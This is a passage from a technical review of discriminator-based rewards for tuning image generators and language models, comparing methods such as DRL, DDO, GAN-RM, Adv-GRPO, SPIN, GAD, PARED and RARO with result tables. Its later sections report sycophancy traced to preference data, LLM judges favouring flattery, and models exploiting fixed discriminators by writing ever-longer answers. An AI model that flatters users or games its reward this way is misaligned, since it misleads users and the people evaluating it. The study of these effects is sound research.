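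SiT's coverage, however, rose from 0.45 to 0.78, so many more real images had a generated image nearby. The two measures can disagree because recall uses balls around generated images, while coverage uses balls around real ones. If a poor generator scatters its images widely, their balls are large and can contain many real images that the generator can't imitate. The untuned model's recall may therefore have been inflated. Coverage doesn't have this weakness, but it requires only one generated image near each real one, so it doesn't measure whether the tuned model produces each kind of image at the right rate.

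### What tuning adds to guidance

For the comparison with classifier-free guidance, Beltran-Velez and colleagues searched for the best guidance strength and the best part of the path to apply it to, for each model and measure. They describe searching strengths from 1 to 3, but their tables include selected values as high as 4. The next table compares the best guided results before and after tuning.

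| Generator | DINOv3 features | SigLIP features | Inception features (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 21.6 → 16.4 | 11.8 → 11.6 | 1.50 → 1.78 |
| JiT | 10.9 → 8.10 | 18.2 → 16.5 | 1.91 → 1.87 |
| REPA | 18.6 → 13.0 | 9.52 → 9.32 | 1.21 → 1.50 |
| RAE | 4.83 → 4.26 | 9.50 → 9.06 | 1.28 → 1.19 |

DINOv2 distance also improved for all four generators, which makes 14 improvements out of 16. But the gains were much smaller than without guidance, because guidance had already corrected much of what the discriminator reward would correct. Tuning cut SiT's DINOv3 distance by 78 percent without guidance and by 24 percent with it.

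Some of the gains are too small to rely on. On validation images, the guided SigLIP distance worsened slightly after tuning, from 13.5 to 13.6 for SiT and from 11.2 to 11.3 for REPA. By that measure, 12 of the 16 guided results improved. The comparison also favours DRL a little, because the search could choose the best λ and guidance for the tuned models, rather than guidance alone.

The gains in DINOv3 features are more convincing. All four gains persisted on validation images, and recall rose from 0.16 to 0.23 for SiT and from 0.24 to 0.35 for REPA. Guidance usually reduces variety, and the tuned models needed less of it. The best guidance strength fell from 3.5 to 2.25 for SiT and from 3.25 to 2.25 for REPA, and the tuned models used guidance only after t = 0.3.

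Tuning can also replace guidance, which saves computation because guidance needs two network predictions at each step. Measured in DINOv3 features, the tuned SiT, REPA and RAE models without guidance beat the best guided base models. In Inception features, however, the guided base model was better for all four generators, so a team that cares mainly about FID has little reason to tune SiT or REPA this way.

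### Why the training leaves guidance out

Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried tuning with the same guidance that developers will later use, but often found training unstable. Adjoint matching relies on a fixed relation between the velocity and the distribution of partly denoised images, which allows a noisy sampler and a deterministic one to produce the same results. Guidance mixes two velocities, and the mixture generally breaks that relation.

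They therefore train only the prediction that uses the class label and apply guidance afterwards. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues do the same with text prompts. They call the practice unprincipled, but note that even without tuning, nobody knows exactly which distribution a guided model samples from.

The guidance formula suggests one reason why the two corrections combine poorly. Suppose that tuning adds Δ to the velocity with the label and leaves the velocity without the label unchanged. The guided velocity then becomes

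v(x, ∅) + w·(v_base(x, c) + Δ − v(x, ∅)) = v_cfg,base + w·Δ

Here v_cfg,base is the guided velocity of the base model. At a guidance strength of w = 2, the sampler doubles the learned correction, so a correction that is the right size without guidance becomes too large. This agrees with the finding that guidance helped less as λ increased. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also attribute that pattern to tuning only the prediction with the label, and they leave training both predictions together to future work.

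### The cost of a run and of a search

Training the discriminator took about 24 to 48 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips for each base model. Each value of λ then needed its own tuning run, which took about 190 GPU-hours for SiT or REPA, 420 for RAE and 500 for JiT. About 40 to 55 percent of that time went into generating paths and their gradients, and the rest into updating the weights.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues call this a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. REPA's pretraining took 1,646 GPU-hours on H100 chips, and one discriminator and one tuning run add about 13 to 14 percent. Trying all five values of λ takes about 950 GPU-hours for tuning alone. With the discriminator, the total is roughly 60 percent of REPA's pretraining compute, although hours on the two chips are not exactly equivalent. For JiT, a five-value search would take about 2,500 GPU-hours.

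The search would be a much smaller addition for SiT, whose pretraining took about 18,300 hours on Google's TPU v4 chips, though the difference in hardware prevents an exact comparison. Developers can also skip the search and use λ = 10, which Beltran-Velez and colleagues found reliable across their four generators. However, a new generator may have a different best value, and developers who care about FID may prefer a smaller λ, which usually gave better FID.

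Beltran-Velez and colleagues believe that they could roughly halve the computation for each run by using fewer steps per path, storing more paths and reusing each path more often. They did not repeat the main experiments with these settings, although JiT's success with 50 steps supports using fewer steps.

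## Other ways to draw a reward from reference images

In the DRL experiments, the reference images were ImageNet photographs, the same kind of data the generators were trained on, and the discriminator stayed fixed during tuning. Five other methods from 2025 and 2026 differ from this setup. Some need only a few hundred reference images, one uses existing detectors of AI-made images as its discriminators, and several keep updating the discriminator as the generator improves. None of them collects new preference labels, but some use reference images that someone chose for their appeal.

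### Ranking images with a small discriminator

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, trained a discriminator called GAN-RM on only 500 target images from JourneyDB, a public collection of images generated by Midjourney. GAN-RM puts a small network on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder and learns to tell the targets from ordinary outputs of the generator to be tuned. The two sets of images don't have to share prompts.

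With only 500 images to learn from, the discriminator also generates extra training labels. It scores a new batch of generated images, and the best join the training set with the label e^(−αr), where r is an image's rank and α controls how quickly the label falls towards 0. Lower-scoring images join with the label 0. When GAN-RM picked the best image for each prompt, the extra examples lowered the FID of its picks only slightly, from 14.48 to 14.18.

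In the main experiments, GAN-RM ranks ten images for each prompt. A developer can keep the best one, which requires no tuning, or fine-tune the generator on the best images. Liu and colleagues also paired the best image with the worst and trained on 20,000 such pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO).

Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so the score can be either the logit or the probability D, and the reward's gradient isn't needed. But selecting the highest-scoring images doesn't target the data distribution. In the earlier example, 60 percent of the base model's images and 90 percent of the real ones were well formed. A perfect discriminator choosing from ten candidates would pick a well-formed image 99.99 percent of the time, so it would remove nearly all malformed images, even though they make up 10 percent of the real data.

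Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO and retrained GAN-RM on the latest generator's images before each round. The table compares the results with those of DPO on about a million human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic.

| Generator | Tuning | FID | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DPO on human labels | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 |
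| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GAN-RM, one round | 66.20 | 0.099 | 19.631 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GAN-RM, three rounds | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 |
| SDXL | None | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 |
| SDXL | DPO on human labels | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 |
| SDXL | GAN-RM, three rounds | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM needed more than one round to overtake human labels on the preference scores. On SDXL, a larger generator, human labels gave clearly higher preference scores than GAN-RM. PickScore is biased toward the human-labelled runs because it was trained on the same Pick-a-Pic data, but ImageReward shows a similar gap.

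FID favours GAN-RM because it measures distance from JourneyDB, the collection of Midjourney images that supplied the targets. A lower FID therefore means the generator's images became more like Midjourney's, not necessarily more like photographs.

Fourteen volunteers compared images from the tuned and untuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 prompts and chose the tuned version's image 74.4 percent of the time. This comparison didn't include the model trained on human labels.

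Even fewer target images were enough for most of the first round's improvement. FID fell to 66.98 with 50 target images and to 66.13 with 500. A few dozen images can apparently convey the general look of a collection, but they can't show how often each kind of image should occur. DRL's discriminator has far more data for estimating those proportions.

The same recipe gave a smaller gain on video. With 500 professional clips as targets, it raised the VBench quality score of the generator VideoCrafter2 from 80.44 to 81.38. An earlier method that combines many specialized vision models had reached 81.93.

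### Pairs made from photographs

DPO needs a better and a worse image, and a photograph can serve as the better one. In RealAlign, Chen and colleagues' method, one network finds the most eye-catching region of a photograph and another repaints it, usually badly. The original photograph becomes the winner and the repainted version the loser. Since the background stays the same, the generator mostly learns which faults to avoid in the main subject. Using a real photograph as the winner also avoids having to choose between two flawed images.

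Photographs are quite unlike the generator's own images, however, so DPO on these pairs has little effect at first. A warm-up stage moves the generator closer to the photographs. It uses a frozen copy of the generator and measures how much better the version in training removes noise from an image x:

s(x) = ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_φ(x_t)‖²

Here x_t is the image with noise added, ε is the noise to predict, and ε_ref and ε_φ are the predictions of the frozen copy and the model in training. For generated images, the current generator's own noise prediction takes the place of ε. The warm-up loss is

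max(−0.001, s(x_generated) − s(x_real))

so training favours improvement on real images over improvement on generated ones, and it stops pushing once the difference reaches 0.001. The score s works as a discriminator even though there is no separate discriminator network.

With 512 pairs, RealAlign did about as well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as DPO did with 851,000 human-labelled pairs. PickScore rose from 20.65 to 21.04 with RealAlign and to 21.03 with human labels. DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, rose from 3.70 to 3.96 with RealAlign and to 3.78 with human labels. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DeQA rose from 4.09 to 4.26 with RealAlign but fell to 3.96 with human labels.

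The two stages mainly improve different scores. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the warm-up alone raised HPSv3, a newer preference score, from 5.98 to 6.83 but barely changed DeQA. DPO alone raised DeQA to 3.93 but HPSv3 only to 6.11. Local repainting isn't essential, because RealAlign worked about as well when Stable Diffusion generated the entire losing image from the photograph's caption.

Chen and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare images for 60 prompts, and the participants preferred RealAlign to both the untuned model and DPO. The results for individual styles, with 15 prompts each, are less certain. RealAlign beat the untuned model on 11 prompts each for anime and concept art. It beat DPO on 9 anime prompts and 10 concept art prompts, which could easily happen by chance.

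### Making the generator its own discriminator

*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (DDO) takes the idea of a built-in discriminator further. It starts with two copies of a generator, trains one and freezes the other. The probability that an image is real is then defined as

D(x) = σ(log(p_θ(x)/p_ref(x)))

where p_θ is the model in training and p_ref is the frozen copy. Training minimizes the usual discriminator loss on real images and images from the frozen copy. As shown earlier, the best discriminator's logit is log(q/p_ref). In DDO the logit is log(p_θ/p_ref), so the two can be equal only if p_θ = q. Once the discriminator is perfect, the generator matches the data.

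DRL learns a logit and then needs reinforcement learning to build it into the generator. DDO does both at once, with only unpaired images and without a reward gradient. It also works for any generator that can estimate an image's probability, including autoregressive models, which produce an image as a sequence of tokens.

Diffusion models can't calculate these probabilities cheaply, so DDO estimates the log ratio from the difference between the two copies' noise-prediction errors, much as RealAlign's warm-up does. Another difficulty is that the log-probability of a whole image can be in the thousands, which makes σ almost exactly 0 or 1 and leaves hardly any gradient. DDO therefore multiplies the log ratio by a small number β. With a suitable weighting of the two parts of the loss, the ideal model becomes

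p*(x) ∝ q(x)^(1/β)·p_ref(x)^(1−1/β)

This is the same as DRL's ideal model at reward strength λ = 1/β. DDO typically uses a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so λ is between 10 and 100, and training to the optimum would overshoot the data by a wide margin. Instead, each round lasts less than 1 percent of the pretraining iterations. The best model from that round becomes the new frozen copy, and training starts again.

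Without guidance, DDO lowered FID for all the generators below.

| Generator | Data | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | CIFAR-10, with class labels | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L | ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| VAR-d30 (autoregressive) | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4.74 | 1.79 |

The improvement for VAR is smaller than it looks, because the untuned model already reached an FID of 2.17 with its developers' special sampling settings. With classifier-free guidance, DDO lowered VAR's FID from 1.92 to 1.73. The best diffusion results took dozens of rounds, though a single round lowered EDM's FID from 1.85 to 1.58.

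Continuing EDM's ordinary training on CIFAR-10 didn't improve FID, but DDO did, using the same real images. This supports one part of the argument for DRL, because comparing real images with the model's own evidently adds something that more regression does not. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also argue that squared error is a poor guide to what people see. DDO's success complicates that claim, because its signal for diffusion models is a difference between squared errors, and it should have struggled if squared error were the main obstacle.

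FID isn't enough to compare DDO with DRL, because it may miss the faults in hands and faces that motivated DRL. The DDO experiments used FID as their main measure and kept the best-performing model from each round, so the final figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Evaluating DDO's models with DINOv2 and SigLIP features would make the comparison much more informative.

### Using detectors of AI-made images as rewards

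Existing detectors of AI-generated pictures can serve as discriminators. RealGen, the method behind Ye and colleagues' photorealism results, uses two of them as rewards. Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model, detects visible faults such as greasy skin and malformed hands, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "real" over "fake". OmniAID detects less visible traces, such as unusual noise patterns. A third score measures fit to the prompt, so that the generator can't gain realism by departing from it.

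RealGen rescales each score within a group of images, adds the three scores and trains with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier. The same reward trains the language model that rewrites users' prompts. This model learned to add requests for "flaws and imperfections" and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". GRPO often scores images made in only a few sampling steps to save time, but these images are noisy and can mislead the detectors. RealGen therefore completes all the sampling steps before scoring an image.

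A general detector is a less exact reward than DRL's discriminator. It learns to separate real images from a mixture of synthetic ones, p_mix, so its ideal logit is log(q/p_mix). Even if RealGen used this logit at λ = 1, the ideal tuned model would be

p*(x) ∝ p_base(x)·q(x)/p_mix(x)

This equals q only if the mixture resembles the generator being tuned. In the three-type example, 15 percent of the base model's images are over-smooth, compared with 6 percent of the data. Suppose the detector's synthetic images are 69 percent well formed, 25 percent deformed and 6 percent over-smooth. Over-smooth images are then equally common among its real and synthetic examples, so the detector does not penalize them. Ideal tuning would cut the deformed share from 25 to 4 percent but leave the over-smooth share at 15 percent.

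The reward improved realism scores that RealGen had not trained on. Ye and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with different rewards and tested the resulting models without prompt rewriting. They measured realism with Effort, another detector, which estimates the probability that an image is real, and with GPT-5, which judged which image in a pair looked more realistic.

| Reward | Effort score (%) | Wins against real photographs (%) |
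|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 12.6 |
| PickScore | 12.8 | 23.0 |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 19.1 |
| Detectors and prompt fit | 31.7 | 43.4 |

The detector reward did best on both measures. Tuning on preference rewards improved the images' realism as measured by GPT-5 but made them easier for Effort to identify as fake. Even the best model's images averaged only 32 percent on Effort, which still rated most of them as likely fake.

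Some of RealGen's gain may also come from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, when Ye and colleagues trained both the prompt rewriter and the generator on data drawn mainly from real photographs. The row without a reward shows the original FLUX.1-dev, so the table can't separate the effect of this fine-tuning from that of the detectors.

### A reward that changes during training

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-GRPO, which updates the reward and the generator together. It tunes Stable Diffusion 3 on groups of 16 images per prompt. The references are also synthetic. Another generator, Qwen-Image, made eight for each prompt.

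In one version, Mao and colleagues start with PickScore and retrain it if the generated images score higher on average than the references, which they take as a sign of reward hacking. They retrain the last two layers of its image encoder to score the references higher than the generated images. Flow-GRPO, their main comparison, leaves PickScore unchanged.

The other version uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder and a small trainable head, as DRL does, but updates the head ten times for every generator update. The head scores both DINOv2's summary of the whole image and a random selection of patches, weighted 70 and 30 percent. The patches give the reward more information about local texture than DRL's discriminator has.

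The head also uses a different training loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − h(real)) + max(0, 1 + h(generated)). The ideal score h is +1 where images are more common among the references than among the generated images, and −1 where they are less common. In the three-type example, deformed and over-smooth images would both get −1, although the deformed ones are much more overrepresented. The score gives the direction of the correction but not its size, so the method depends on retraining to determine when to stop.

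With PickScore as the starting reward, Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82 and well above the untuned model's 21.70. Human evaluators nevertheless preferred Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's. The abstract and results section report a 70.0 percent win rate for image quality. The introduction lists the same figure for aesthetics, but quality is probably correct because the detailed results support it. The 72.4 percent win rate for aesthetics in the abstract comes from comparing the DINOv2 version of Adv-GRPO with untuned Stable Diffusion 3.

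The number of judgements behind these percentages is also unclear. The main text describes 12,000 judgements across ten comparisons, or 1,200 for each, while the appendix describes 300. A 70 percent win rate from 1,200 independent judgements has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the 300 judgements cover all ten comparisons, each has only about 30, and the margin is about 16 points.

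Retraining PickScore didn't remove all its bias. The retrained version won 72.6 percent of aesthetics comparisons against untuned Stable Diffusion 3 but did worse on image quality. The DINOv2 version improved on the untuned model in aesthetics, quality and fit to the prompt. It also won 93.5 percent of quality comparisons against Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, even though its PickScore was only 21.90.

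### Fixed or retrained discriminators

The methods can now be compared side by side.

| Method | Reference images | Compared with | Discriminator during tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRL | ImageNet photographs | Base model's images | Fixed |
| GAN-RM | 500 images from JourneyDB | Current generator's images | Retrained each round |
| RealAlign | 512 selected photographs | Current generator's images, then altered photographs | Built into the generator |
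| DDO | Original training images | Frozen copy's images | Built into the generator, with a new frozen copy each round |
| RealGen | Real images used to train the detectors | Synthetic images used to train the detectors | Fixed |
| Adv-GRPO | Images from Qwen-Image | Current generator's images | Retrained repeatedly |

A fixed discriminator gives the generator one clear target during tuning. Its scores also keep the same meaning throughout, so a developer can compare early and late versions of the generator. But its mistakes go uncorrected for the whole run.

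A retrained discriminator can correct such mistakes. Its ideal logit is log(q/p_now), where p_now is the current generator's distribution, so the reward shrinks to zero as the generator approaches the data. However, the same score may mean different things from one version of the discriminator to the next, and training the generator and discriminator together can be unstable, as in generative adversarial networks.

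Retraining also affects the KL penalty. Suppose that every round uses a perfect new discriminator and reaches the exact optimum at λ = 1, but the penalty always measures distance from the original base model. Each round then gives

p_new(x) ∝ p_base(x)·q(x)/p_now(x)

The first round starts from p_base and produces q, as in DRL. In the second round, the discriminator cannot distinguish generated images from the data, so every image gets the same reward. Only the penalty remains, and it pulls the generator back to p_base. The third round produces q again, and the cycle repeats.

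Updating the generator in small steps would stop this oscillation, but the generator would settle at a compromise distribution proportional to √(p_base·q). In the three-type example, it would produce 79 percent well-formed images, 11 percent deformed and 10 percent over-smooth, which is still far from the data distribution.

With a retrained discriminator, the generator can match the data only if the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the generator. DDO replaces the frozen copy with a more recent one, and Adv-GRPO's objective penalizes distance from the previous version. However, nothing then keeps the generator close to the original base model, so small errors can add up over many rounds.

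The published experiments don't isolate the effect of retraining. The closest comparison is between Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO, which both start from PickScore and use similar training methods. But retraining also gave Adv-GRPO information from Qwen-Image's reference pictures, which Flow-GRPO lacked. A fairer test would add a third run that trains PickScore on the same references once and then keeps it fixed. If that run did as well as Adv-GRPO, the references would explain the improvement, and repeated retraining would be unnecessary.

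GAN-RM's results are similarly ambiguous. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first round lowered FID by 5.9 points, and the next two lowered it by 1.2 and 1.4. The later gains may come from better discriminators or simply from more training.

Retraining the discriminator can also fail to keep up with the image generator. Mao and colleagues report in their appendix that the generated images scored higher than the references throughout training. If those scores came from the retrained reward, the discriminator never regained the ability to rank the references above the generated images.

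A fixed discriminator seems the better starting point for a modest correction towards a known dataset. DRL's results show that it can work, and the KL penalty limits how far the generator moves from the images on which the discriminator trained. Retraining the discriminator makes more sense when tuning moves the generator a long way or starts from a reward with known biases, such as PickScore.

### How taste returns through the references

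Replacing preference labels with reference images doesn't necessarily remove people's tastes from the reward. Suppose that someone selects the references from a larger collection with distribution q, and that s(x) is the chance that they keep image x. The selected images then have a distribution proportional to q(x)·s(x), and the ideal discriminator learns the reward

log(q(x)/p_base(x)) + log s(x) + constant

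The first term is DRL's reward for realism. The second rewards whatever the selector favors, as inclination does in a preference score. If a vivid photograph is five times as likely to be kept as a plain one, it gets an extra reward of log 5 ≈ 1.6. With ideal tuning at λ = 1, the ratio of vivid to plain images in the model's output is five times the ratio in the full collection.

For RealAlign, Chen and colleagues began with 25,096 professional photographs already selected by photography websites and an aesthetic filter. They kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness, repainted them, and discarded pairs whose PickScores differed too little. From the remaining 4,041, they chose the 512 photographs with the highest PickScores. Human preferences therefore influenced the training set through PickScore, although nobody labelled the 512 pairs.

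An experiment without these three steps shows what the selection contributed. The table gives the improvement over untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Selection of photographs | PickScore | ImageReward | DeQA (image quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| Highest PickScores only | +0.40 | +0.16 | +0.26 |
| All three steps | +0.39 | +0.22 | +0.26 |

When Chen and colleagues used RealAlign without selecting the photographs, image quality improved almost as much, but nearly three quarters of the gain in ImageReward disappeared. Their conclusion that the method doesn't depend critically on how they select photographs is therefore fair for image quality but not for ImageReward. Selection by PickScore mattered most. Adding the colour filter made little difference, so vivid colour isn't the obvious explanation for the effect on ImageReward. PickScore also measures how well an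 image fits its caption, so the selected photographs may have had more accurate captions.

When popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai replaced the photographs as references, PickScore rose by 0.92 and ImageReward by 0.58, more than twice the gains from photographs. DeQA rose only slightly more than it had with photographs. This suggests that the preference scores don't mainly measure realism, because real photographs should then have been the better references.

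References from another generator also bring in that generator's faults. An ideal discriminator for Adv-GRPO would reward closeness to Qwen-Image, so perfect tuning at λ = 1 would reproduce Qwen-Image's style and mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 chose Qwen-Image's picture over a real photograph in only 18 percent of pairs, and the researchers criticized the overly smooth skin in Qwen-Image's pictures. Mao and colleagues list richer colour saturation among the improvements from their DINOv2 reward. The references are a likely source of it, so the 72.4 percent win rate for aesthetics may partly reflect a liking for Qwen-Image's style.

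Sometimes a developer chooses reference images to express a preference. Mao and colleagues used sets of anime and science-fiction images to teach Stable Diffusion 3 those styles. Liu and colleagues used 15,690 safe images to discourage harmful output from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a measure of inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18. The generated images also matched their prompts less closely, with CLIPScore falling from 0.698 to 0.591. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a safe image can't fully match an unsafe prompt.

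DRL and DDO are less likely to introduce a new preference, because their references come from the data the generators were meant to learn. The choices made in collecting that data still matter, but tuning doesn't add another round of selection. RealGen's references are harder to check because they are the real images its detectors were trained on, and a developer who downloads only a finished detector can't see which images those were.

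## Discriminator rewards for language models

Developers often tune chatbots on people's choices between two answers, as they tune image generators on choices between two images, and raters' tastes affect the scores in both cases. A discriminator can replace the preference labels for text too, but this is harder than for images because no gradient passes from the discriminator to the language model, and the human writing that could serve as reference data contains many mistakes.

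### What raters like in an answer

When people rate text, their best-known preference is for answers that agree with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts the early studies. Perez and colleagues found that larger language models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Later work found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced part of it to preference data, in which raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Rejecting annotators who disagree with the others, as ImageReward's creators did, can't remove a preference that the annotators share.

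Raters also mildly favour long answers, and tuning can magnify this preference. According to a 2025 estimate cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1 percent of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent in PRISM, two public datasets. If a reward model learned only this rule, a 57.1 percent win rate would correspond to a score difference of 0.29. Ideal tuning would then make a long answer 1.3 times as likely as an equally probable short one at λ = 1, and 17 times as likely at λ = 10.

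Preferring longer answers is partly reasonable, since they may contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. It also identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to interact with a correction for length. A developer who penalizes length may therefore get shorter answers that flatter the user or sound too certain.

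Language models that act as judges can have stronger biases than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the two on pairs of answers in which one answer had an added bias. When that bias was sycophancy, the judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An even split doesn't show that these people liked flattery, so a rater's taste for it may depend on whether the answer agrees with the rater's own views. The judges' bias matters here because several studies below rely on such judges.

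### A score without a gradient

A language model writes an answer y to a prompt x one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x)·p(y₂|x, y₁)·p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂)·…

DRL relies on the gradient of the discriminator's logit with respect to the pixels. Pixel values are continuous, but a language model samples discrete tokens, so the gradient can't pass through the sampled text to the model's weights.

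Policy-gradient methods need only the score r(y). They use the identity

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y)·∇log p_θ(y|x)]

which holds because ∇p = p·∇log p. The model writes several answers, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, works this way.

The drawback is that each score contains little information. For a 256 × 256 colour picture, the reward gradient has 196,608 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A 500-token answer gets a single score, which doesn't identify the good or bad sentences.

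Text also has an advantage because a language model can calculate the exact probability of any answer. The model can therefore act as its own discriminator, as in DDO, and train without policy gradients.

### Self-play against reference answers

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced such a method, called SPIN, a year before DDO. A frozen copy of the model writes an answer y′ to a prompt that already has a reference answer y. Training then minimizes

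−log σ(f(y) − f(y′)), where f(y) = β·log(p_θ(y|x)/p_frozen(y|x))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reference answer as the winner. The best f equals the log density ratio log(q/p_frozen) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the ideal new model has the same formula as DDO's. The new model then becomes the frozen copy for the next round.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the dialogue dataset UltraChat200k, and SPIN reused 50,000 prompts from that dataset. Over four rounds, the model's average on six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and common sense, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Further ordinary training on the full dataset added no more than about one point. As with DDO on images, comparing the reference data with the model's own samples helped more than further training on the reference data alone.

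The six benchmarks are a good independent check because they have fixed answers and were not part of the training signal. The model's MT-Bench score also rose, from 5.94 to 6.78, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-4, which assigns the scores, and the Turbo models that generated UltraChat's reference dialogues all come from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues call these reference answers human, but a model wrote them. The results therefore show that a model can learn more from a stronger model's answers, but leave open whether human writing would work as well.

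### Why a fixed discriminator rewards long answers

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2025) trains a discriminator to distinguish a student model's answers from those of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), needs only the teacher's text. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that produces one score per answer, and it trains with the Bradley–Terry loss. The student trains with GRPO, and the discriminator keeps updating as the student improves.

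The table shows GPT-4o's scores for answers to 500 held-out prompts. All the students belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student's parameters | Before training | Ordinary training on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Ye, Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so GPT-4o wasn't a fully independent judge, even though it didn't supply the reward. They also asked people to compare answers from three of the student models. GAD won more than half of the judgements and lost fewer than 30 percent in almost every comparison, which makes the improvement more convincing.

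When Ye, Dong and colleagues instead trained a discriminator in advance and kept it fixed, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With the retrained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found a similar failure and identified its cause. The discriminator in their method, PARED, is a logistic classifier that uses only eight features of an answer: its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. It compares the tuned model's answers with demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. The table shows how often the tuned model beat the original, ignoring ties.

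| Features | Fixed discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With all eight features, the fixed discriminator gave longer answers higher scores, and average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, the discriminator ranked the model's answer above a demonstration about 92 percent of the time. Retraining the discriminator corrected this, as did removing length from the features.

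This comparison isolates the effect of retraining better than the image experiments do, and it suggests that a fixed discriminator can work if it has no easy shortcut. DRL may avoid this shortcut because its images all have the same number of pixels, while an answer can keep getting longer.

PARED's evaluation is only partly independent. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and Gemma 3, another Google model, supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour a particular style or length. They also trained directly on the two ratings, without a discriminator. With Qwen, direct training won 73.8 percent of comparisons with the original model, fewer than PARED's 85.8 percent. With a small Gemma model, it did better than PARED, winning 75.9 percent to PARED's 61.8 percent.

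### A critic that checks the answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both writer and critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the writer's, reasons about them in words, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it does better to declare a tie when it is less than 55 percent sure. The writer gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. If the writer becomes as good as the expert, the critic can only guess, so it declares ties and the writer gets a steady reward.

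The method, RARO, was tested on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must write an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems, and the poetry task compares the model's poems with published ones.

| Training | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poetry, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary training on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
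| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not applicable |

Cai and colleagues evaluated RARO's math answers with an exact answer checker and its poems with GPT-5. RARO's reward used neither, although the researchers chose the math checkpoints by their performance on separate validation questions. GPT-5 also wrote the prompts for the poetry dataset, and its judgments may differ from those of human readers.

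RARO's critic judges correctness as well as resemblance to an expert's style. Its instructions for mathematics are to decide which answer is correct, and in a published example it recalculates both expressions. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, it always declared a tie, and a smaller model's DeepMath accuracy fell from 41.3 to 35.9 percent. For Countdown, the demonstrations came from GPT-5, and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve, so a wrong answer was strong evidence that the model being trained had produced it.

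Retraining can make a critic stop detecting tricks it used to catch, and the writer can then use them again. Half of the critic's comparisons therefore use the writer's earlier answers. Without those earlier answers, accuracy on the same DeepMath test fell to 35.4 percent. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly uses persistent comparisons to stabilize the discriminator's reward in GAD.

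### When the reference text is wrong

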